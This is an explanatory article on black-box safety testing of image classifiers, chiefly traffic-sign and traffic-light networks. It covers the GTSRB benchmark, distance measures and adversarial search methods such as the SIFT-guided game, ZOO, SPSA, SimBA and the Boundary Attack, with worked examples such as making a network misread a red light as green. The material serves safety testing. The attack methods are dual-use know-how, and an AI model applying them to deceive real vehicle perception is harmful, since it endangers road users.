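# Black-box testing of deep networks for safety-critical use: the case of traffic-sign recognition

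## What is black-box testing, and why are traffic signs a common test case?

In black-box testing, a tester judges a system only by its outputs for chosen inputs. The tester either cannot look at the code or internal structure, or chooses not to. Engineers tested ordinary software and electronic units this way long before machine learning. The method is especially important for deep neural networks because nobody writes their behaviour down as rules. Instead, training adjusts a network's weights, which may number from thousands to many billions, using labelled examples. Engineers can seldom tell from the finished weights what the network will do with a new input. In safety-critical uses, where a wrong output can injure or kill someone, much of the evidence of safety therefore has to come from tests.

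Research on such tests often uses networks that recognise traffic signs, mostly for practical reasons. The images are small, so a tester can run many thousands of them on an ordinary computer. The traffic code gives every sign one correct meaning, and a large set of labelled photographs has been free to download since 2011. Many cars on the road already read signs, so outsiders can compare laboratory findings with real products. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a contest for programs designed to prove properties of networks, still includes networks trained on those photographs. It justifies the choice by citing the role of signs in road safety and the difficulty of recognising signs that are partly hidden or shown in manipulated images.

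### What goes in and what comes out

An image classifier turns pixels into scores. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value. *DARTS* (2018), a study of attacks on sign recognition, uses photographs of 32 by 32 pixels with all values scaled between 0 and 1, so each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier outputs one score for each class of sign, and the label is the class with the highest score. As a last step, many networks convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Engineers often read these as probabilities, but a network that gives scores of 0.99 is not necessarily right 99 times out of 100.

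*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network of this kind for 43 classes of German signs. Two layers slide 48 small filters in total over the image to pick out local patterns, and two more layers combine the results into a score for each class. The layer sizes imply about 273,000 weights, which is very few by current standards.

### Levels of access

A tester with white-box access to this network can read all 273,000 weights. More usefully, the tester can calculate how a slight change in each of the 3,072 input values would affect each score, and so learn which changes make an error more likely. A tester with grey-box access may know the number and type of layers, or have the training photographs, but doesn't have the weights. A tester with black-box access can only submit an image and record the output, an exchange called a query.

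A tester learns much more from a query when the network returns scores as well as labels. Suppose a tester darkens a photograph of an 80 km/h sign and the score for "80" drops from 0.97 to 0.71. The label has not changed, but the drop shows that darkening brings the network closer to a mistake, so the tester can try darkening the image further. A tester who receives only labels gets "80" both times and learns almost nothing from the query. Work on black-box testing therefore has to state whether it assumes access to scores, because a method that needs them cannot be used on a product that outputs only labels.

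Many people who need to evaluate a network have only black-box access. A car maker may buy the camera, chip and recognition software as one unit from a supplier who treats the weights as a trade secret. Regulators and consumer organisations usually work with the finished car, as do academic researchers who buy or rent one. They normally cannot see even the network's scores. *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* (Menon, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a camera behind the windscreen scans the road and the car shows the driver the sign on the instrument cluster, the central screen or a head-up display. Somebody testing from the passenger seat sees an icon or no icon, and cannot tell how close the decision was.

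Developers with full access also run black-box tests. The same set of images can test any network, whatever its internal structure, so they can compare designs on equal terms.

### Perturbations and distances

A test often starts with a photograph that the network classifies correctly. The tester then changes the photograph, for example by altering a few pixels, adding noise, darkening it or rotating it. Any such change is called a perturbation. If a small perturbation causes the network to misclassify the photograph, the altered image is called an adversarial example. The term comes from security research, where an attacker makes the change on purpose, but the definition doesn't depend on intent, and safety engineers can use the same images to look for weaknesses.

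The change must be small enough to leave the sign recognisable, since otherwise the old label would no longer be correct. Testers therefore limit the distance between the original and changed images, commonly using one of three measures. The L0 distance is the number of values that differ. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L∞ distance is the largest single difference.

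An image of three grey pixels shows how they differ. The pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A toy classifier adds the three values and outputs "80" if the sum is above 1.5 and "30" otherwise. The sum is 1.6, so the output is "80", which we assume is correct. The table shows two ways of darkening the image by the same total amount.

| Image | Pixel values | Sum | Label | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
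|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 1.6 | 80 | – | – | – |
| One pixel much darker | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.3 | 30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All pixels a little darker | 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | 1.3 | 30 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

For the last row, the L2 distance is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = √0.03, or about 0.17. Both altered images are adversarial examples. The image with one dark pixel is closer to the original by L0, but the evenly darkened one is closer by L2 and L∞. A tester who limits the L∞ distance to 0.15 could find only the evenly darkened image, while one who allows a single changed value could find only the image with the dark pixel. A claim that a network withstands small changes therefore means little without the distance measure and the limit.

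The same thing happens at full size. Brightening all 3,072 values of a sign photograph by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of about 5.5. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values and gives an L2 distance of only 1.7. (Some studies count changed pixels for L0 and others count changed values, so this pixel counts as one or three.) None of the measures follows human vision very closely. Rotating the photograph by a few degrees may change nearly every pixel and can make all three distances large, but any driver could still read the sign.

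### The German benchmark

Much of the research in this field uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public set of sign photographs made for a competition in 2011. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues described how they built it in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). They recorded about ten hours of daytime video from a car on different types of German road in March, October and November 2010, and labelled 144,769 images from it, showing 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. A car may record only five images of a sign when it passes quickly, but up to about 250 nearly identical ones when it passes slowly. To even this out, they discarded every sign with fewer than 30 images and kept 30 evenly spaced images of each of the others. They also discarded every class with fewer than nine signs.

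That left 51,840 images of more than 1,700 signs in 43 classes. They are usually split into 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images, one fewer in total than the published figure. All images of one physical sign went into the same part, so no sign appears in both training and testing. Class sizes vary widely. Speed limits make up about a third of the data, and the selection rule allowed classes with only nine signs, or 270 images, compared with an average of about 1,200 images per class.

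The competition had two stages. More than 20 teams took part in the first, held online in January 2011. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues report in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* that a few teams began submitting many slightly adjusted entries to the leaderboard, which fitted their methods to the test images. The organisers then limited each team to ten entries. For the final in August, they handed out new images on site, and the teams had about 80 minutes to classify them.

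The organisers also measured how well people do on the same images. They divided the test set among 32 volunteers, who saw each cropped photograph in its original form, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast, and then clicked on a class. To find out how well a skilled person can do, they tested eight people on 500 other images and asked the best of them to classify all 12,630 test images. GTSRB's *Results* page lists the human average and the networks' results. The table's counts of misclassified images are calculated from the percentages.

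| Who or what classified the images | Correct | Wrong images out of 12,630 |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 98.84% | about 147 |
| Best single person | 99.22% | about 99 |
| Committee of convolutional networks (winner, 2011) | 99.46% | about 68 |
| Network with three spatial transformers (later entry) | 99.71% | about 37 |

A committee here is a group of separately trained networks whose outputs the program averages. A spatial transformer is a part of a network that learns to shift, turn or scale the image before the rest of the network classifies it. The committee's lead over the best person was statistically significant (p = 0.014), and people have often cited the result as the first case of a machine beating humans at a complex visual task. The result is narrower than that description suggests, because the volunteers were looking at tiny, blurred cut-outs of a kind they never see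 while driving. They couldn't see the surrounding road or watch the sign grow larger for a second or two, as a driver would.

The errors are more informative than the ranking. More than 15% of the committee's errors came from one physical sign, a diamond-shaped priority sign. The committee misclassified about half of its images, those in which overexposure had nearly washed out the yellow centre. People generally have no trouble with this sign because no other has its shape. Over 70% of the best human reader's errors were on speed limit signs, mostly in low-resolution images where the digits run together. A safety engineer needs to know which signs a reader gets wrong, because two readers with similar error totals can fail on quite different signs.

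These figures are dated. The organisers published the correct answers to the final test set in August 2011, so later entrants could tune their methods against it, and submissions ended in July 2020, according to GTSRB's news page, *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*. Current networks make almost no errors on the benchmark. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) trained a modern network on GTSRB and measured 99.9% accuracy on its official split. The same network's accuracy fell to between 87% and 89% on computer-generated pictures of the same 43 classes, depending on the rendering software. On CATERED, another synthetic set, it was 77.1%, but CATERED is itself difficult, and even a network trained on it reached only 86.1%.

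Networks trained only on the group's rendered signs scored about 98% on the real photographs, so the rendered pictures cannot be very far from reality. The drop more likely means that the rendered set covers more variation than GTSRB does, and that part of a near-perfect GTSRB score comes from the similarity of its training and test images.

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result by a different method in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*. They assembled more than a million sign images from around the world and trained 19 models on them, leaving out all German images. The best model classified 94.97% of the GTSRB test images correctly, an error rate about 17 times that of the last leaderboard entry. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because the study uses 454 sign categories instead of 43, which allows more possible wrong answers.

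### What the benchmark leaves out

Each photograph is already cropped to one sign with a narrow margin around it, so the benchmark does not test whether a network can find the sign. It also has no images without a sign, so it cannot measure how often a network would report a speed limit on the back of a lorry or on an advertisement.

The 12,630 test images in GTSRB are also not independent trials, because many show the same physical sign. GTSRB's *Dataset* page confirms that the training data has 30 images of each sign. If the test set follows the same rule, as the 2012 description implies, it shows only 12,630 ÷ 30 = 421 different signs, and an error on one image makes an error on the next image of the same sign more likely. Anyone who calculates a failure rate as if all 12,630 images were independent will overstate how much evidence there is.

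The selection rules also removed difficult cases. At 25 frames per second, 30 images correspond to 1.2 seconds, so a sign that the car passed quickly, or that came into view late from behind a tree, may not have qualified. Discarding 27 classes removed rare signs. Sielemann and colleagues rendered 211 classes of German sign, nearly five times the number in GTSRB, including some introduced only in 2020. GTSRB has no night images. It does include small and indistinct signs, but overall accuracy doesn't show how well a network recognizes them. Zhao and colleagues reported accuracy on small signs separately for their own collection. ResNet50, a standard network, was right on 92.6% of all test images and on 87.7% of those smaller than 30 by 30 pixels.

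The signs in GTSRB are all German. Most European countries use similar designs, but the sets of classes only partly overlap. For *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the network designers also tried their networks on Belgian and Chinese photographs. Only 23 of the 62 Belgian classes and 15 of the 58 Chinese ones had a counterpart in GTSRB, so they had to drop the rest.

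### From the classifier to the car

The classifier is one component of a traffic-sign recognition (TSR) system. In *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images* (2013), Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues split the task into two stages, detecting the sign in the full camera image and then classifying it. They wrote that classification might be regarded as solved, given perfect detection. That is a strong condition, because the detector can miss a sign entirely or draw its box so badly that the classifier receives only part of the sign.

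*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a complete system, with parts before and after the classifier, that runs on a computer small enough to fit in a vehicle. A detector marks regions that may contain a sign, and the program widens each region slightly to allow for imprecise boxes. It follows each sign from frame to frame, classifies it repeatedly, and combines the results in a vote weighted by confidence. It also applies hysteresis, keeping its current answer until the evidence for a different one is clearly stronger. One misclassified frame will therefore usually have no effect on the output. An error that lasts longer could still affect it, and the error on the overexposed priority sign in GTSRB persisted through half of the images. Whether an adversarial example for the classifier leads to a failure of the car thus depends on how long the error lasts and on everything around the classifier.

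The hazard also depends on what the car does with the label. If the car only displays an icon, a misread sign can cause harm only when the driver missed the real sign and trusts the icon. If the car sets its own speed from the label, a 30 km/h sign misread as 80 can send it through a residential street at 80, with about seven times as much kinetic energy as at 30. The opposite mistake is usually less serious. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades every possible confusion between GTSRB classes from 0 to 2, with 2 as the most dangerous. Reading a 30 sign as 50 gets a 2 and reading a 50 sign as 30 gets a 1, while the benchmark's own score counts each as one wrong image.

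Maps and other sensors can keep some of these errors from causing harm. If the camera misreads a speed limit sign, the reading will conflict with the permanent limit stored in a digital map, and a cautious design then uses the lower value. If the camera misses a stop sign, the map may still mark the junction and radar may detect a crossing vehicle, although radar cannot determine who has priority and the warning may come late. A missed deer warning matters less if the car detects the deer. The protection is weakest where the sign is the only source of the information. When a road crew puts up a temporary 30 sign, for example, the map still has the old limit, and radar can detect the metal plate but not the number.

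## How can a search find a misread image without seeing inside the network?

No map or radar can correct a misread temporary speed limit, so a tester needs to find the images that the classifier gets wrong. The tester can change a photograph little by little and query the network after each change, but there are too many possible changes to try them all. Even if the only change allowed is to turn a pixel fully black or fully white, a greyscale photograph of 32 by 32 pixels offers 2,048 ways to change one pixel, about 2.1 million ways to change two, and about 1.4 billion ways to change three. A tester with white-box access can calculate from the weights which pixels matter most and skip nearly all of these changes, but a tester with black-box access can't see the weights and needs another way to choose which changes to try.

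Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, used a standard image-processing algorithm to find the parts of a photograph that stand out, and wrote a search program that tries those parts first. They expected a network to be most vulnerable at the visible structures that people also use to recognise an object. The 2018 conference version has the same figures.

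### From keypoints to pixels

The algorithm is the Scale-Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), which David Lowe developed for recognising objects in photographs long before deep networks became common. It makes several copies of the photograph, each more blurred than the last, and subtracts each copy from the next. The differences show spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings, and heavier blurring brings out larger spots. SIFT then halves the size of the image and repeats the process. It marks a keypoint wherever a value is higher than all its neighbours, or lower than all of them, in the same difference image and the adjacent ones. It finds much the same keypoints when the object is nearer, farther away or rotated, and it never queries the network.

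Wicker and colleagues describe each keypoint with four numbers: its two coordinates (x, y), its size s, and its response strength r, which is higher when the keypoint persists across many levels of blur. The table shows an invented example, a grey 32 by 32 photograph of an 80 km/h sign with four keypoints, with coordinates measured from the top left corner.

| Keypoint | What is there | Position (x, y) | Size | Response | Weight |
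|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left edge of the 8 | 10, 16 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B | Inside of the 0 | 20, 16 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| C | Rim of the sign | 26, 7 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| D | Branch in the background | 3, 29 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The weight is the keypoint's share of the total response, so A has 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25. Keypoints alone do not cover every pixel, and a weakness may lie between them. The method therefore spreads each keypoint into a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around its centre. Under keypoint i, the probability of choosing the pixel at (p, q) is approximately

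Gᵢ(p, q) = 1 / (2πsᵢ²) × exp(−[(p − xᵢ)² + (q − yᵢ)²] / (2sᵢ²)).

The weighted sum of these distributions is a Gaussian mixture, which assigns some probability to every pixel in the image. In the example, the pixel at the centre of A has a probability of about 0.25 ÷ (2π × 2²), or 1.0%, compared with 0.1% if every pixel were equally likely. C has the largest weight but spreads it over a larger area, so the pixel at its centre has a probability of only 0.4%.

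This formula has a product sign in both versions of the paper, but a mixture is a weighted sum. Multiplying the four distributions would give a single narrow peak near (10.5, 20), about four pixels below A, where there is no keypoint. The weights would also have no effect, because they would only multiply the result by a constant. The product sign is probably a misprint, since the paper's appendix describes drawing a keypoint according to its weight and then drawing a pixel from that keypoint's distribution, which is the same as drawing from the weighted sum.

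### A game with two players

Wicker and colleagues treat the search as a game between two players, both parts of the search program, who take turns. Player I picks a keypoint. Player II then picks one or more pixels and makes them lighter or darker. The program submits the changed image to the network, and if the label is still correct, player I picks again. A play ends when the network outputs a wrong label or when the image's distance from the original exceeds a limit set by the tester. The tester can accept any wrong label or ask for a particular one, such as "green" for a red traffic light.

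The reward for a play is 1 divided by the distance between the original and the final image. If the tester measures L0 distance and the network misreads the image after two changes, the reward is 0.5. After ten changes it is 0.1. A play that passes the limit without an error is scored the same way, so it always earns less than a play that finds an error within the limit. The nearest adversarial example that the players can reach therefore earns the highest reward.

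These rules use the network's label but not its scores, so in principle a tester could play the game against a product that outputs only labels, although each changed image requires one query.

Player II comes in three versions:

- A cooperative player II chooses the pixel and the change that give the highest reward. The two players then search together for the smallest change that causes an error.
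- An adversarial player II chooses the pixel and the change that give the lowest reward. The result shows how much player I can achieve by choosing keypoints alone. The name can mislead, because this player works against the search and so in the network's favour.
- A random player II, which the paper calls "nature", draws the pixel from the Gaussian mixture and chooses lighter or darker at random.

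With best play, the cooperative version gives the smallest distance, the adversarial version the largest, and the random version one in between. The gap between the cooperative and random results can show how easily the network would fail by accident. If the cooperative game ends after 2 changes and the random game after 40 on average, the network is vulnerable to a few exact pixels, which an attacker might find but dirt on the sign would seldom hit. If the random game ends after 4 changes, almost any disturbance near those keypoints is enough to cause a misreading, which is more dangerous in ordinary driving. The main experiments used only the cooperative version, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

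### Tree search on a speed-limit sign

No computer can play every possible game. Wicker and colleagues estimated that even images of about 30 by 30 pixels have roughly 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, states, so they used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games such as Go. The program keeps a tree with the original photograph at its root and a branch for each possible move. For each branch, it stores the number of plays that went through it and the sum of their rewards. It then repeats four steps.

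1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root and follows the most promising branch at each point until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a branch there for each possible next move.
3. **Simulation.** From each new branch, it plays random moves until the play ends. It draws keypoints according to their weights and pixels according to the Gaussian distributions.
4. **Back-propagation.** It adds the reward to every branch on the way back to the root and increases their play counts by one.

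"Most promising" has an exact meaning in the selection step. The program calculates for each branch

mean reward + √(2 ln n / nⱼ),

where n is the number of plays that have reached the fork and nⱼ is the number that then took this branch. The first term favours branches that have led to small changes. The second favours branches that the program has seldom tried and might be underrating.

Suppose the search can change at most ten pixels on the invented 80 sign. The first round adds a branch for each keypoint and simulates one play from each. After these four plays, one per branch, the second term is √(2 ln 4), or 1.67, for every branch.

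| First keypoint | How the play ended | Reward | Selection value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misread after 3 changes | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| B | Misread after 5 changes | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| C | Limit passed at 11 changes, no error | 0.09 | 1.76 |
| D | Misread after 8 changes | 0.13 | 1.79 |

These four plays use 3 + 5 + 11 + 8 = 27 queries. The program selects A for the next round. For simplicity, each further round in this example adds only one play, and the next play through A needs four changes. A's mean reward drops to 0.29, and its selection value drops to 1.56 because the program has now tried A more often. B's value rises to 1.99 although no new play has gone through B, so the program tries B next.

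The rule spreads its effort widely. If the mean rewards settled near 0.30, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.13, the first 40 plays would divide into about 13 for A, 10 for B, 8 for C and 9 for D, because rewards this small have little influence beside the second term. A follow-up by the same group, *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018), replaced the mean reward with the distance limit divided by the mean distance. After the first round, A would then have 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 instead of 0.33, and C would have 0.9 instead of 0.09, so the better branch would stand out much sooner.

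After a set time or number of rounds, the program commits to the branch with the highest mean reward, which here is A. The tree search continues from that point to choose player II's move. Suppose this move turns the pixel at (9, 15) white, and after one more move of the same kind the network outputs "30". The program has found an adversarial example at an L0 distance of 2 and keeps it as the best so far.

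The search stops when its time runs out or when it has gone 1/ε rounds without finding a closer example. The tester sets ε, so a value of 0.1 means ten rounds without improvement. Stopping this way does not show that the closest example found is the closest that exists. In the invented case, changing a single pixel might be enough to cause a misreading. Only a search of the whole tree could rule that out, and the paper's conditional safety guarantee depends on such a search.

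Someone also has to check that the changed image still shows an 80. An 8 differs from a 3 along its left edge. Two white pixels there in a 32 by 32 image will hardly mislead a person, but thirty could turn the 80 into a 30, and the network would then be right to classify it as a 30. A search that concentrates on the features people use runs this risk more than one that scatters its changes, and the distance limit is only a rough safeguard.

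### Results on digits and small photographs

Wicker and colleagues compared their method with others on two standard collections. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. CIFAR10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights for MNIST and one with about 1.25 million for CIFAR10, and selected 1,000 images at random from each collection. The search had one minute per image. Player II changed one pixel per move and set it to the highest or lowest possible value. The mean L0 distance of the adversarial examples was 14.1 on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR10.

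Wicker and colleagues compared these results with figures for two white-box attacks, which they took from Carlini and Wagner's paper rather than running the attacks themselves. The Carlini-Wagner attack solves an optimisation problem using the network's gradients, which show how each score responds to each input value. Its mean distances were 8.5 on MNIST and 5.8 on CIFAR10. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) first changes the pixels that it calculates have the most influence on the scores. Its two variants had mean distances of 17 and 20 on MNIST, and 25 and 20 on CIFAR10.

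According to a footnote in their paper, the Carlini-Wagner figure for colour images counts changed pixels, while the others count changed values, and a colour pixel has three values. The 5.8 pixels could therefore be anything from 5.8 to 17.4 values. That range includes the game's result of 9, so the CIFAR10 figures cannot show which method made smaller changes. MNIST images are grey, with one value per pixel, so this problem does not affect the MNIST comparison, in which the game needed about two thirds more changes than the white-box attack.

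Wu and colleagues later compared the tools on the same networks, using the first 1,000 test images of each collection and measuring every distance by counting pixels. They used only images that the network had classified correctly, because some tools count an already misclassified image as an adversarial example at distance zero. The table gives the mean distances from both comparisons.

| Method | MNIST, first comparison | MNIST, rerun | CIFAR10, first comparison | CIFAR10, rerun |
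|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner (white-box) | 8.5 | 7.07 | 5.8 pixels | 3.52 pixels |
| SIFT-guided game (black-box) | 14.1 | 27.96 | 9 values | 9.19 pixels |
| JSMA (white-box) | 17 and 20 | 33.86 | 25 and 20 values | 19.61 pixels |

The game again needed fewer changes than one white-box attack, JSMA, and more than the other, Carlini-Wagner, but this time it was much farther behind Carlini-Wagner. It needed about four times as many changes as Carlini-Wagner on MNIST and 2.6 times as many on CIFAR10. It also lost most of its speed advantage. In the first comparison, Wicker and colleagues stated that JSMA takes several minutes per image and the Carlini-Wagner attack ten times as long. In the rerun on MNIST, JSMA took 3 seconds, the game 12 and Carlini-Wagner 17.

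The game's mean distance on MNIST doubled between the comparisons. The network, the images and the settings may all have contributed. The CIFAR10 figures are harder to explain. If each move altered all three colours, nine changed values would be only about three pixels, yet the rerun gave 9.19 pixels. Either the search did far worse the second time, as it did on MNIST, or the original 9 was already a count of pixels. The published figures are not enough to tell which, so the 9 is best treated as approximate.

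Individual results also vary widely around the averages. For two MNIST digits, the search found errors after changing two pixels, and Wicker and colleagues confirmed that it could not have done better. On VGG16, a much larger network for everyday photographs, their published examples needed between 113 and 287 changes.

### Traffic lights in place of traffic signs

The paper's abstract names traffic-sign recognition as an application, but the experiments on safety-critical networks use traffic lights. The one test outside the computer, in which the team photographed a printed adversarial image, also uses traffic lights. The company Nexar had published more than 18,000 dashcam images for a competition, each labelled red, green or no traffic light. Wicker and colleagues tested the winning network, which was more than 90% accurate.

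The network takes colour images of 112 by 112 pixels, with three values per pixel, or 37,632 values in total. Over 1,000 images, the search changed the label by altering 4.85 values on average, fewer than two pixels' worth, and took 0.303 seconds per image. Altering one pixel made the network label a red light as green, with a score of 90%.

The team then looked for the most dangerous error by accepting only changes that made the network output "green". They left out images the network already classified as green. The search succeeded on all 500 that remained, with a mean L0 distance of 3.23 and a mean time of 0.21 seconds. If each move altered all three values of a pixel, a mean of 3.23 implies that one pixel was nearly always enough. The 500 images may not all show red lights, because images without a traffic light would also have remained.

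This is strong evidence that the Nexar network was fragile, but much weaker evidence about cars. The network won a public competition and was not part of a product, and it made errors on nearly one image in ten without any search. Wicker and colleagues describe a similar traffic-light example as somewhat artificial, because a real controller would also use other sensors. A faulty camera sensor can produce a single bright pixel, but at an arbitrary position. The search finds at least one harmful position in each image but doesn't count them all, so its results can't be used to calculate how often such a fault would cause an error.

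The results are also early. Huang, who co-wrote the paper, called the testing of deep networks "a one-year old baby" in the lecture slides *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. The networks were small and came from public example code or a competition entry. The distances measured on them are weak evidence of how a sign classifier in a current car would behave. The first paper has no figures for sign classifiers, but Wu and colleagues extended the work to networks trained on GTSRB.

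### Do networks fail where people look?

Wicker and colleagues claim that feature extraction can identify the parts of an image where a network is most vulnerable. But in their appendix they caution against assuming that SIFT, their feature extraction method, picks out the same features as a trained network. They explain that the search adjusts the weights of the keypoints as it receives the network's outputs. They add that the tree search can also learn which regions matter from random starting weights, but more slowly.

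If that is right, SIFT speeds up the search but isn't essential to it, and a successful search doesn't prove that people and networks rely on the same features. A direct test would run the same search twice with the same number of queries, once with SIFT weights and once with all pixels equally likely to be chosen. The comparison with Carlini-Wagner and JSMA can't replace this test, because those attacks differ from the game in many ways besides how they choose pixels.

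SIFT is also an imperfect stand-in for human vision. It finds spots of contrast, whether they belong to a digit or to a branch behind the sign. In its usual form it ignores colour, which drivers use to tell kinds of sign apart. SIFT would find little in the washed-out yellow centre of the overexposed priority sign that the winning networks in the GTSRB competition misread.

Later work by the same group, *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018), guides the search with the network's scores instead of keypoints. The program changes each pixel on its own, measures how far the score for the correct class falls, and ranks the pixels by that drop. It then combines the changes, starting from the top of the ranking, until the label is wrong, and removes any unnecessary ones. The program doesn't need the network's weights, but it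 does need many queries. Even two trial values per pixel mean 1,568 changed images for one MNIST digit, although a graphics processor can handle them in one batch.

In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, this ranking led to mean distances of 10.85 pixels on MNIST and 2.62 on CIFAR10, compared with 27.96 and 9.19 for the SIFT-guided game. It was also far faster on MNIST, by a factor of 357 according to Ruan and colleagues, or about 73 when calculated from the running times that Wu and colleagues list. Wu and colleagues' new tool, DeepGame, groups pixels into features using the same kind of ranking and reached mean distances of 6.11 pixels on MNIST and 2.86 on CIFAR10.

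These tools changed the search as well as the features, so SIFT may not have been a poor guide. For this comparison, DeepGame used a different algorithm, A*, which estimates from the scores how far each image still is from an error. The settings listed by Ruan and colleagues show that they ran an older tool, DLV, in a mode whose name indicates a two-player search with SIFT features. In the figures from Wu and colleagues, DLV reached distances of 13.02 pixels on MNIST and 3.52 on CIFAR10, less than half those of the SIFT-guided game, though it took about three minutes per MNIST image. If those figures come from the same settings, much of the game's disadvantage was due to its search method rather than to SIFT.

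Some direct evidence suggests that the two kinds of feature overlap. Wu and colleagues divided a CIFAR10 photograph of a ship into ten groups of pixels according to their influence on the network. The most influential groups roughly traced the ship's silhouette, which is also what a person would look at. In each of the top three groups, changing one value was enough to cause an error. On a GTSRB photograph of a 70 km/h sign, changing one pixel was enough in each of the top five groups. These results come from only two images, and the overlap with the silhouette is a judgement by eye.

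For a tester who receives scores, the later results favour measuring how the network reacts to changed pixels over guessing from the image which pixels matter. A tester who receives only labels cannot rank pixels by how much changing them lowers a score, so a guide drawn from the image may still be useful. The comparisons above report distances and seconds, and do not measure how many queries SIFT would save that tester.

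## How much do the results depend on the search method?

Besides the SIFT-guided game, there are search methods that use scores, labels alone, or a second network that the tester can inspect. They need anywhere from a few queries per image to hundreds of thousands. The number matters because a tester may have to run every query through a supplier's unit at the speed of its camera. At 25 queries a second, 6,000 queries take four minutes and 200,000 take more than two hours. If time runs out before the search finds an error, the network looks more robust than it is.

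### Estimating slopes from scores

White-box attacks are fast because the tester can calculate the gradient, the slope of a score for each input value. A tester who receives scores can measure these slopes instead. Chen and colleagues did this in *ZOO* (2017), short for zeroth order optimisation. The program queries the network twice, once with one input value raised slightly and once with it lowered by the same amount, then divides the difference between the two scores by the difference between the two input values.

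Suppose a photograph of an 80 km/h sign has a pixel with a red value of 0.50. At 0.51 the network's score for "80" is 0.968, and at 0.49 it is 0.972. The slope is (0.968 − 0.972) ÷ 0.02 = −0.2, so raising the red value by 0.1 should lower the score by about 0.02 if the slope stays the same.

That took two queries for one value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the full gradient takes 6,144 queries, and the program has to measure it again after each change to the image. A search of 100 steps would need more than 600,000 queries. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives a figure of 240,000 queries for one gradient of an image of 200 by 200 pixels. The program would need 120,001 if it only raised each value and compared the result with the unchanged image.

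ZOO avoids most of this work by measuring a few randomly chosen values at a time and changing only those. Changing neighbouring pixels together also reduces the work. A 32 by 32 image divided into blocks of two by two pixels has only 768 values to measure.

A program can also change all 3,072 values at once. It makes a random pattern of +1s and −1s, adds a small multiple of the pattern to the image for one query, and subtracts it for the next. The two scores give the slope along the whole pattern, and multiplying the pattern by that slope gives a very rough estimate of the gradient. The program repeats this with s patterns and averages the results:

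gradient ≈ (1/s) × Σ ξᵢ × [S(x + αξᵢ) − S(x − αξᵢ)] / (2α),

where x is the image, S the score, ξᵢ a random pattern and α the size of the change. The average works because each value's own slope enters its estimate with the correct sign every time. The slopes of the other 3,071 values enter with random signs and tend to cancel out. The method is known as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA).

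An estimate from s patterns takes 2s queries for any image size, but it is less accurate for larger images. One measure of accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. For an image with D values, this cosine is roughly √(s / (s + D)). With 3,072 values, that gives 0.18 for 100 patterns, 0.37 for 500 and 0.63 for 2,000. Even the estimate from 100 patterns usually points the search in a useful direction, and it needs 200 queries instead of 6,144.

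### Random search on scores

Random search does not use slopes. The simple black-box attack (SimBA) picks a direction at random from a fixed set and moves the image a small step that way. If the score for the correct class falls, the program keeps the change. Otherwise it tries the same step in the opposite direction. Each attempt takes one or two queries, but a search may need many attempts.

Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, changed the goal of the search from lowering the score of the correct class to raising the score of the most likely wrong one. In tests on GTSRB images of 150 by 150 pixels, using a small network with 96% accuracy, their version reached its final success rate in fewer iterations than SimBA. They plot success against iterations and give no query counts, so the saving in queries is uncertain.

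The Square Attack, another random search, changes square patches at random positions. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) describes an adaptive version that Li and colleagues tried on a GTSRB network in 2021.

### Searching with labels only

If the network returns only labels, a small change to the image usually doesn't change the output, so the measured slope is zero. The Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting with a heavily altered image that the network misclassifies. It moves this image towards the original photograph in small steps and keeps only the steps after which the label is still wrong.

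A simple way to begin is to mix two photographs. Suppose the network gives the label "30" to an even mix of an 80 sign and a 30 sign, and "80" to a mix with three quarters of the 80 sign. The label changes somewhere between these two mixes. Each further query halves the interval, so about ten queries in all locate the change to within a thousandth of the distance between the photographs. A mix at this point is no use as a test, because it shows neither sign clearly. But small random changes to it are informative again, since some flip the label and others do not.

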